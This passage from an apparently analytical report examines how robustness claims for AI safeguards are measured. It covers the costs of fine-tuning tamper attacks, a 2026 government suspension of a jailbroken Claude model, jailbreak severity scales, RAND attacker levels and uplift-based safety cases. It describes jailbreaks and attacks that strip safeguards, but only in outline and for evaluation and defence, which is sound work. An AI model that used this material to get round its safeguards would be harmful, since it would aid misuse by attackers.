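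The models in *Deep Ignorance* were far below this cap. Their original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the fine-tuning attack. If computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, repeating the training on the same hardware would take about 61,000 GPU-hours, or $245,000 at $4 an hour. The tests covered attacks that cost $136 in computation, so a model could be shown to resist much more expensive attacks before retraining became cheaper.

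The practical cap is probably lower for a filtered model, because the attacker doesn't have to repeat the training on text the filter kept. If the documents removed by the stricter filter were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens, a twelfth of the total. Training the filtered model on that much text would cost roughly $21,000 in computation. An attacker who wants help with only one subject might also manage with a smaller model.

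For the largest models, training from scratch costs far more than most attackers could pay, so tamper resistance could in principle protect against nearly everyone. But this cap on the attacker's cost falls as computation gets cheaper and training methods improve, even if the protected model never changes. It also falls when someone else releases a comparable model. If that model has no effective safeguards, the attacker can download it instead, and making the first model more tamper-resistant will not raise the attacker's cost.

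## The Claude Fable 5 dispute and the scales for rating jailbreaks

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and no common scale existed for settling the question. Here too, the main issue was what an attacker could get elsewhere.

### The order and the suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 is the same model, its safeguards had to prevent the public from using those abilities.

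On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees (Fortune, 2026). The department used its export-control powers, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script to detect the cut-off and lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time that day.

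Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. Their prompts had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. 9to5Mac quotes a slightly different account that an administration official gave Axios, in which another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The official may have been using one name for both versions.

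The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

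The 99 per cent figure is for one known technique. It doesn't show how well the new classifier would do against someone who adapted the technique to get past it, and adaptive attackers have beaten many defences that had blocked every older attack.

### Two readings of one bypass

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defended the order. Anthropic had argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't force the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks replied that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government acted. CNAS writes that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

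There is a reasonable case for acting quickly. The vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found were a lower bound on what their technique could produce. Three days after the launch, officials could hardly have known whether the technique would also make Fable 5 find flaws that no other tool could. If it did, any delay would have given attackers more time to use it.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Axios reported that the administration had already tried to stop the release. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised this when it discussed the jailbreak with the company.

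In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

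About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook chief security officer Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that the controls took the best tools away from defenders, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, said Amazon's findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models.

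Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of what else the technique could do. A problem that eight models can all solve is too easy to show whether one of them is much stronger than the rest. A more informative test would use the technique on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique gave access to just one kind of routine defensive work, but the company has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

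Anthropic says such an ordinary request counted as a jailbreak because its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. It calls these extra refusals a "safety margin" and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, Amazon's technique got the model to answer requests within this margin but not the dangerous ones. On a model with a smaller margin, the same request might have needed no jailbreak. A more cautious developer can therefore have more reported jailbreaks, so the number of reports is a poor measure of danger.

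Anthropic distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unblock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. It knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when it announced the model's return. FAR.AI's paid search, published in July, also found none.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when nobody can fully solve a class of security problem, organisations need a standard way to describe severity to decide what to fix first. Software companies already have one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July 2026.

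The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes and adding the scores.

Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or help that makes experts much faster, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful part.

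Breadth measures how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

The other two axes measure the attacker's effort at different stages. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it then takes to turn the technique into a working attack. A high score on either axis means low effort. A technique that takes months to discover but works on the first try for anyone who reads about it would score low on discoverability and high on ease of weaponisation.

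AISI's experts spent ten hours developing their jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex, which bears on discoverability. They allowed 200 tries per request, which bears on ease of weaponisation, because Anthropic gives a low score to jailbreaks that need many retries.

The discoverability axis still combines effort and secrecy. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It scores zero if it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Suppose a trusted researcher finds a jailbreak in ten minutes and tells only the developer. The first rule would give it the full score, and the second would give it zero. The first seems better, since someone else could find the same jailbreak just as quickly.

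The sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which Anthropic allows raters to raise but not to lower. They might raise it because one output is dangerous by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it because the weakness will take a long time to fix or because the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other unfixed ones. The rule prevents a rater from accepting all four scores and then lowering the level because the total looks too high.

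If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, the bottom of the scale, however broad, easy and well known it is. By this rule, Amazon's jailbreak, which led the government to restrict the model for 18 days, would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with three examples in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in a widely used piece of Java software. The model's output is the same in all three, and only the tools available to everyone else differ. Two examples are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw, and these get a higher rating. The third uses a present-day model. Log4Shell is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

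### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. Like the CJS scale, the framework covers only cybersecurity. It has four components, each with a score from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the two ends of each:

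| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools and models | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a highly knowledgeable person to steer it | A novice can run an automated task with little effort |
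| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending on computation, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components make up severity and the last two make up likelihood. The framework adds the two parts to give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how far the other scores can move that rating in either direction, so a technique that is easy but gives attackers nothing new can't get the top rating. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful, but ordinary measures, such as the platform's own policies, should deal with it.

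The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, and Tom's Hardware suggests, without confirmation, that Anthropic may have helped to write it. For the top capability gain score, Anthropic's draft refers to what human experts can do, while the Forum's framework refers to what the same model could do without safeguards. The Forum's version is easier to test, because a developer can give the same tasks to the jailbroken model and to the one without safeguards. But a complete jailbreak of a weak model might meet that standard and still give attackers nothing new. It would then fit the descriptions of both 3 and 0, so raters would presumably have to check for 0 first.

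The two scales also use different evidence of how hard a jailbreak is to find. Anthropic mentions months of specialist work, whereas the Forum mentions money spent on queries, access and equipment. An automated search might cost $50,000 but take one person only a weekend. A jailbreak found that way would count as hard to find on the Forum's scale, but not obviously on Anthropic's. Neither scale seems to require a measured number of hours or dollars, though either figure would make the score easier to check.

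Both scales rate a technique rather than the damage it does in a particular product. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft instead says that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data or automated actions. The same jailbreak might do little damage in a chatbot that can only write text, but a great deal in an agent that can open a company's customer records. A developer can use a general rating to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a company that has connected the model to its own systems needs to consider what the model can access.

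### When other models catch up

Both scales compare a jailbreak with existing tools, so its rating can fall even if the model is not fixed. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps flood a website with traffic until the site stops working. Criminals can already buy this as a service, so the jailbreak adds little unless it enables a better attack than the ones for sale.

The comparison makes sense for a developer deciding what to fix first, because blocking an answer that a free tool also gives will inconvenience defenders and barely slow attackers. But it makes the rating depend on what other companies release. If one of them releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models are rated less severe, even though attackers as a group are better off. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models had the same weakness.

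A worse problem arises if "existing tools" include other jailbroken models. Suppose two equally capable models can each find flaws that nothing else can, and somebody jailbreaks both in the same week. Each jailbreak has a capability gain of zero compared with the other. Both developers can then report a finding of the lowest severity, although the two jailbreaks together have given attackers an ability they didn't have a week earlier. Raters could avoid this by excluding from the comparison any model that performs the task only when jailbroken, or by giving the two jailbreaks one joint rating.

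A rating also needs a date and a list of the tools in the comparison. Otherwise a reader in 2028 who sees a zero from 2026 can't tell what attackers could do at the time, or whether another rater would have chosen different tools. Anthropic named the models it compared with Fable 5, so anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could check the result.

### Adding up the scores

The scores on both scales are ordinal: they rank jailbreaks but don't measure how far apart they are. A 3 for capability gain is worse than a 2, but nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 1 to 2, or as large as a step on another axis. Adding the scores treats all these steps as equal.

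In an invented example with only two axes, one jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain and 1 for ease, a total of 4. Another scores 2 and 3, a total of 5, so it ranks higher. If the designers had labelled the top level of capability gain 6 instead of 3, to reflect how much worse it is, the first jailbreak would have totalled 7 and ranked higher. Both sets of labels put the levels of capability gain in the same order, so the order alone can't show which jailbreak is worse.

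One defence of adding the scores is that they may work like logarithms. If each step multiplies the risk by a fixed factor, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the risks, which is a sensible way to combine an attack's harm with its probability. Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit". The defence works only if a step multiplies the risk by the same factor on every axis. Suppose a step of capability gain multiplies the risk by 10 and a step of discoverability doubles it. A jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain and 1 for discoverability then has a relative risk of 10³ × 2 = 2,000, and one that scores 1 and 3 has 10 × 2³ = 80. Both total 4, but the first is 25 times as dangerous.

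A scale like this also can't represent a gain of exactly zero, because repeatedly multiplying a positive risk by 10 or 2 never gives zero. That is a good reason to have a separate rule for zero, as Anthropic does.

An earlier scoring system uses measured shares instead of ordinal grades. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, describes an example jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers with an average quality of 80 per cent. The score is a weighted average of these four shares, multiplied by ten. Subjects and quality count for 30 per cent each, companies for 25 and models for 15, so this jailbreak scores 6.95 out of 10.

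Anyone can check most of these inputs by running tests, but the weights are still a choice. 0DIN's formula also has no term for capability gain, so a jailbreak that worked perfectly on every model and subject would score 10 even if all the answers were in a library book. The newer scales try to include capability gain, which matters most for harm but is harder to measure than the quantities 0DIN uses.

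The scales' designers could also drop the sum and agree on a rating for each combination of scores. With four components and four possible scores each, the Forum's framework has 256 combinations, and a few rules would cover most of them. Software security teams already have such a method, SSVC, which uses decision trees. Experts would still have to judge which combinations are worse, but they would state those judgments openly instead of leaving them implicit in the sum.

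### Who assigns the scores

Anthropic invites researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the bug-bounty company HackerOne and reviews the submissions itself. A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own product has reasons to prefer low scores. Anthropic has promised to begin emergency measures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, and a high rating could alarm customers or lead to another government order.

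The floor doesn't remove this incentive, because the rater still chooses the four scores used to calculate it. Capability gain has the most influence and leaves a lot of room for judgement, since the rater has to pick the tools for comparison and decide whether they can do the same thing. Reducing that score from 1 to 0 cancels the other three, so a developer who wanted a low rating could get one without breaking the floor rule.

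Other raters have interests too. A researcher may get a larger reward or more publicity for a critical jailbreak, and a competitor may benefit if a rival has to withdraw a model. CAISI has the expertise to provide an outside rating, and Anthropic has promised government testers early access to its models and safeguards. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Fable 5, so CAISI would in effect be reviewing its own department's decision. The Forum's members are the companies whose models it would rate.

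A practical remedy is for several raters, including some from outside the company, to score the same jailbreak separately and publish their scores and reasons. If they all give it a 1 for capability gain, it matters less that one of them works for the company, but if their scores range from 0 to 3, the scale is too vague to support a decision about withdrawing a model. The Forum plans to test Version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and has invited comments until 21 December 2026. Until then, it advises against relying on the ratings.

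## Which attackers a safeguard must stop: security levels and safety cases

The difficulty of an attack depends on who attempts it, since a jailbreak that works for an expert may be useless to a novice. Some security standards therefore define the budget by type of attacker, which covers money, skill, time and access at once. For example, a developer might claim that its safeguards stop lone amateurs but not intelligence agencies.

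### RAND's five levels

The American research organisation RAND (2024) set out a scale of this kind in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity (OC) by the resources they can commit to a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Money | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
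| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal group or industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

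The highest budget is a million times the lowest, and the steps between them are uneven. RAND treats the levels as thresholds on a continuum, so an attacker with $100,000 falls between OC2 and OC3. OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, who have far less money than a criminal group but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND groups the two because defending against either takes a similar investment.

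Each of the five security levels (SL) corresponds to one of the five kinds of attacker. A system at SL3, for instance, can "likely thwart" OC3 attackers. The wording is weaker for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

To set these levels, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing a model's weights, from cracking passwords to armed break-ins. Experts rated how feasible each one was for each kind of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then generally placed each protective measure at the lowest level where the attack it prevents scored above 1, and adjusted these placements after consulting the experts again. The levels are based on expert opinion and known past attacks, not on trial attacks against systems built to each level. The experts agreed less about the strongest attackers, so SL4 and SL5 are probably the least reliable levels.

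The ratings also apply to one operation at a time. If a system stops 98 per cent of OC4 operations, attackers who run 100 independent operations against it have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and a single theft is enough. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of this size a year, though not all against one company.

RAND also warns against measuring security by the price of an attack when the attacker is a state. Developing a way to break into a web browser might cost $500,000, but an agency that already has one can use it again for much less.

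Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply the same five levels to research know-how, which an employee can leak in a conversation. They present the scale as a way to work out what it would take to protect a given asset from a given attacker. The scale doesn't specify which attackers a company ought to stop. Their experts judged some attacks, such as using exposed passwords, to be feasible even for OC1, because they exploit the defender's mistakes.

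### Why misuse is different

RAND's 2024 security levels concern only the theft of model weights. The report explicitly excludes misuse of a model through the developer's own service, and the scale doesn't directly apply to such misuse.

Stealing a model's weights requires a break-in, whereas a jailbreaker can open an account like any other customer. FAR.AI put the price of a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at about $58, which is well within an OC1 budget, but no one would expect to steal a leading model's weights for that amount. However, a thief needs to succeed only once and can then remove the safeguards from a private copy. Someone who misuses the service needs its help repeatedly, which gives the developer time to notice and close the account.

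RAND ranks attackers by capacity, and each level includes the capacities of those below it, so a system that stops OC4 should also stop OC1. With misuse, the order can change, because the attackers who gain most from a model may be the ones with the fewest resources. A state weapons programme has its own scientists and may learn little from a chatbot that could help a novice much more. A developer deciding which attackers matter therefore has to consider how much the model would help them (uplift) as well as their capacity.

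Stein-Perlman (2025) points out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that a sophisticated thief might sell or publish stolen weights, or store them carelessly. So if a company protects its weights from extremists but not from states, extremists may still get them.

### The attackers that developers name

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in 2025. In two of the most detailed policies, from Anthropic and OpenAI, the rules on biological misuse focus on people with limited skills.

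Anthropic at first described these people as having "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". When it introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that the matching safeguards were mainly for chemical and biological threats from actors with "relatively modest resources and expertise". The second description is vaguer, since it is unclear whether a biology graduate with $20,000 has relatively modest resources.

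OpenAI sets its "High" biological threshold at the point where a model gives meaningful help to "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" who wants to create a known threat (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws, describes cyber risk as lowering barriers for "malicious actors", a term that doesn't specify the attackers' skill or resources. OpenAI (2026) said then that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

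These definitions mostly describe whom a model could help. Developers use them to decide when a model needs safeguards, but they don't establish which attackers those safeguards will stop. A novice who can't find a jailbreak may still be able to copy one that an expert has posted online. Safeguards meant to stop novices therefore have to withstand experts too, at least those who publish their jailbreaks.

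For the theft of weights, developers' claims come closer to RAND's categories. Stein-Perlman compared four companies in August 2025:

| Developer | Attackers it claimed to stop |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most attackers, including "organized cybercrime groups" and "corporate espionage teams" |
| Google DeepMind | Those covered by SL2, meaning most opportunistic professionals |
| OpenAI | None named |
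| xAI | "a motivated non-state actor" |

None of the four companies claimed to stop attacks by states. Anthropic also excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman calls this exclusion dubious, because an outsider who hacks such an employee gains the same access. He considers DeepMind's claim credible but inadequate for the risk, and xAI's claim very implausible. These are one critic's judgements, based on public documents. The claims were also made under older policies, and Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with version 3.0.

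METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might apply the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Before developing a model with dangerous cyber, chemical or biological abilities, the draft's hypothetical developer has to reach RAND's security level 3 (SL3), which METR describes as stopping "most malicious attackers". The draft also calls for protection against insiders. The code doesn't prescribe the draft's risk tiers or their safeguards, so another developer could choose different ones.

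The draft's security requirements do not apply to a model that is less capable than an open-weight model already on the market, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. For misuse of biological and chemical knowledge, METR's developer must verify that "thousands of hours of red-teaming" cannot discover a universal jailbreak. This requirement sets a budget in hours but does not specify who does the red-teaming.

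### From effort to risk

A developer that names its attackers still has to show that its safeguards stop them, which it can do in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows the British Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer can argue either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that the safeguards keep the risk low even though the model has it.

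AISI's published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse set out five steps. The developer states which attacker and scenario the safeguards must address, describes the safeguards, tests them, plans further tests for after release, and then writes a safety case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through these steps for an imaginary developer. Three of the six people who wrote it, including Davies, work at AISI.

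Clymer and colleagues consider a novice attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The novice has more money than an OC2 attacker but less skill than an OC1 attacker, and so doesn't fit any level on RAND's scale. This attacker makes a serious attempt, defined as one lasting more than two weeks, to cause large-scale harm.

The developer first measures how much effort the safeguards add. Experts write a set of requests like those a novice would need to make, and a red team tries to get them answered. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards) and plots each tester's results against the hours spent.

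The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. The main red team keeps its accounts, but whenever the system would have banned one, the developer adds the hours that a second team needed to get around a ban to the main team's total time.

The next task is to estimate how those hours affect an attacker's chance of success. Suppose that a novice makes Q requests an hour to an assistant without safeguards, so that r requests take r/Q hours. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) hours, then

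p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards. The attacker gets the same help but needs longer to get it. If 100 hours of work would give a 1 per cent chance of success without safeguards, and the safeguards take 20 hours to defeat, the attacker needs 120 hours for the same chance.

Attackers differ in how long they are willing to work. The developer therefore averages the chance of success over the whole distribution of working times. The risk is

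R = a × D × (average chance of success)

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. Uplift is the difference between R with the protected assistant and R with no assistant at all. (The paper's printed formula for the second case uses p_pre, evidently by mistake.)

### An example with two groups of attackers

In an example with invented figures, two groups of attackers target the same assistant. The first consists of 800 people a year who each spend 25 hours on an attempt, spread over several weeks. The second consists of 100 people who each spend 200 hours. Each group spends 20,000 hours in total.

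Each hour of work adds one in a million to an attacker's chance of success with the assistant's help, and one in ten million without it. A successful attack causes $1 billion of damage. Each attacker has to get past the safeguards once, which takes either one hour or 20 hours, and can then use the assistant freely for the remaining time.

| Expected harm per year | 800 people, 25 hours each | 100 people, 200 hours each |
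|---|---|---|
| No assistant | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Safeguards take 1 hour to defeat | $19.2 million | $19.9 million |
| Safeguards take 20 hours to defeat | $4.0 million | $18.0 million |

With the stronger safeguards, each person in the first group has only five useful hours left. Together they have 4,000 hours, and 4,000 × one in a million × $1 billion is $4.0 million. People in the second group still have 180 hours each. Raising the required effort from 1 to 20 hours therefore cuts the harm the assistant adds by 88 per cent for the first group (from $17.2 million to $2.0 million), but by only 11 per cent for the second (from $17.9 million to $16.0 million).

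This comparison depends mostly on how much time attackers are willing to spend. Doubling the damage or the number of attempts would double every figure in the table but leave both percentages unchanged. Those inputs still matter to a developer that must keep total risk below a fixed limit, because a tenfold error in either makes the estimated harm ten times too high or too low.

The evidence is weakest for the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience, which all come from surveys of experts. A red team can measure, at least roughly, how long the safeguards take to defeat, although Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes measuring resilience to new attacks as "an active research area". In the example safety case, the only evidence that the uplift model is conservative enough is "Expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues call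 it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is generally better than none.

A developer can compensate by making cautious assumptions, for example that every attacker is patient. But Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution is "crying wolf" and burdens companies unnecessarily. In the invented example, a developer with a limit of $10 million a year would release the assistant if it expected the first group but not if it expected the second.

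The answer also depends on whether attackers must defeat the safeguards once or repeatedly, and on whether they share jailbreaks. If every hour of help required another 20 hours of jailbreaking, a person with 200 hours would get fewer than ten hours of help and would do better without the assistant. If one of the 800 impatient attackers published a working jailbreak, the rest could skip the 20 hours, and expected harm would rise from $4 million to almost $20 million.

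Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after release. Its red team watches for jailbreaks online and can buy them on black markets, as a novice might. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example figures, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices needed time to use it. One month would be far too long if an attacker could cause serious harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case unresolved.

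### GovAI's proposed safeguard levels

Even if two developers follow this method, readers can't compare their results unless both report the same things. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 proposal from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), asks developers to use shared benchmarks and to report results for each category of biological risk. It also asks them to report how easily attackers can get past the safeguards, how useful the model is to someone who does, and how often it refuses harmless requests. Refusals matter because a model that refused every question about biology would be hard to misuse but of no value to a medical researcher.

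Developers would report separately on each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. They would also specify how the safeguards must improve as the model becomes more helpful to attackers, and how to reassess the safeguards when somebody finds a new weakness. Vetted scientists could have fewer restrictions in exchange for extra oversight.

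GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels" for judging whether a model is adequately protected against different attackers. These would do for misuse roughly what RAND's security levels do for theft, and would cover access controls and monitoring after release as well as the model's own refusals. The sketch is preliminary, and combining the parts is difficult. An average could hide a serious gap. If the same model takes 40 hours to jailbreak on one platform and 10 minutes on another, the average is about 20 hours, but an attacker who can use either platform needs only 10 minutes.

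### When another model is easier to misuse

Attackers can also choose which company's model to use. FAR.AI found cheap universal jailbreaks for two of the four models it tested, so an attacker whom one of the other models refused could switch to one of those two.

This can greatly reduce the benefit of one developer's safeguards. In the invented example, suppose a competitor offers an assistant that is 80 per cent as helpful and takes one hour to jailbreak. When the first developer raises its own requirement to 20 hours, the impatient attackers move to the competitor. Expected harm falls from $19.2 million to $15.4 million, instead of to $4.0 million. The first developer can still report that its assistant adds no harm, because these attackers would now do just as well without it.

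The patient attackers choose the better assistant. After 20 hours of jailbreaking it, they still have 180 hours to use it, which is worth more to them than 199 hours with the weaker one. Strong safeguards on the most capable model therefore matter most against people who would otherwise use abilities that no other model offers.

Several developers have written this problem into their policies. Stein-Perlman quotes clauses from August 2025 in which OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic reasoned that the extra risk "attributable to us would be small". Google DeepMind wrote that its measures would be effective for society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. xAI's policy had no such clause. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)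 likewise describes the risks to society as depending on "the actions of many developers".

The reasoning is sound for a single company, but if two developers with equally weak safeguards both follow it, neither will improve. OpenAI's clause addressed part of this problem by requiring the company to announce the change, show that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The last condition would stop OpenAI from becoming the attackers' easiest option, but they could still use the competitor's model.

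## Should every robustness claim state a budget?

Each of the eight cases measures the attacker's budget in its own way, and few of the units convert into one another.

| Case | Unit | What it captures | What it misses | Converts to another unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | Distance ε | How far an input may move | Effort of the search, larger changes | Only to limits under other norms |
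| Repeated attempts | Tries or queries | Persistence | Effort per try, risk of a ban | To money, at a price per query |
| Computation | FLOPs | Work done by machines | Skill and access | To GPU-hours and money, for given hardware |
| Expert hours | Hours | Skilled work | Luck, tools, differences between experts | To money through wages, but not to a novice's hours |
| Money | Dollars | Anything with a price | Tools and skills the attacker already has | To whatever is for sale |
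| Tampering | Documents, training steps or tokens | How much the attacker must add or retrain | Difficulty of planting or finding the data | Steps and tokens to computation |
| Severity ratings | Ordinal grades | Harm and ease together | Distances between grades | No |
| Type of attacker | Levels or descriptions | Money, skill, time and access together | Differences within a type | Partly, where a level lists money and time |

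### Why conversions fail

Ehghaghi and colleagues chose FLOPs partly because a factor for the hardware or the rental contract converts them into energy, GPU-hours or dollars. They acknowledge that FLOPs don't reflect memory limits, delays or how much of the work can run in parallel. An attack that takes 1,000 GPU-hours may finish in an hour if 1,000 GPUs can share the work, but it takes about six weeks if each step has to wait for the last.

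An attacker's skill can't be converted into computation at a fixed rate. In FAR.AI's tests, trying one combination of techniques chosen by one experienced red-teamer was as likely to produce a universal jailbreak as trying about 12 random combinations on Grok 4.5, or about 26 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate also changes as automated attacks improve. In February 2025, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* reported that automated attacks couldn't break language models without considerable manual work, even with no limit on changes to the input. A year later, AISI had an automated technique that generated universal jailbreaks.

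An attacker who lacks a model's weights may be unable to make up for this with any amount of computation on a smaller open model. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a small open model and sent them to a larger one, with limited success. They attributed this result to the quality of the attack text and the robustness of the target.

Reporting robustness as a ratio removes the unit of effort, but the ratio still varies by attack and can depend on very few successes. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model to look for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation. They divided the attacker's average effort per request by the attack success rate (ASR) to get the effort per successful jailbreak, then compared this with the figure for the undefended model. Depending on the attack, they measured effort in turns of conversation, separate attempts, search iterations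 or reformulations. The defence multiplied the effort per jailbreak by 3.1 against one attack and by 122 against another. The second attack had an ASR of 1.7 per cent, or two successes in 120 requests, so two more successes would have cut the multiple from 122 to about 61.

### The case for stating a budget

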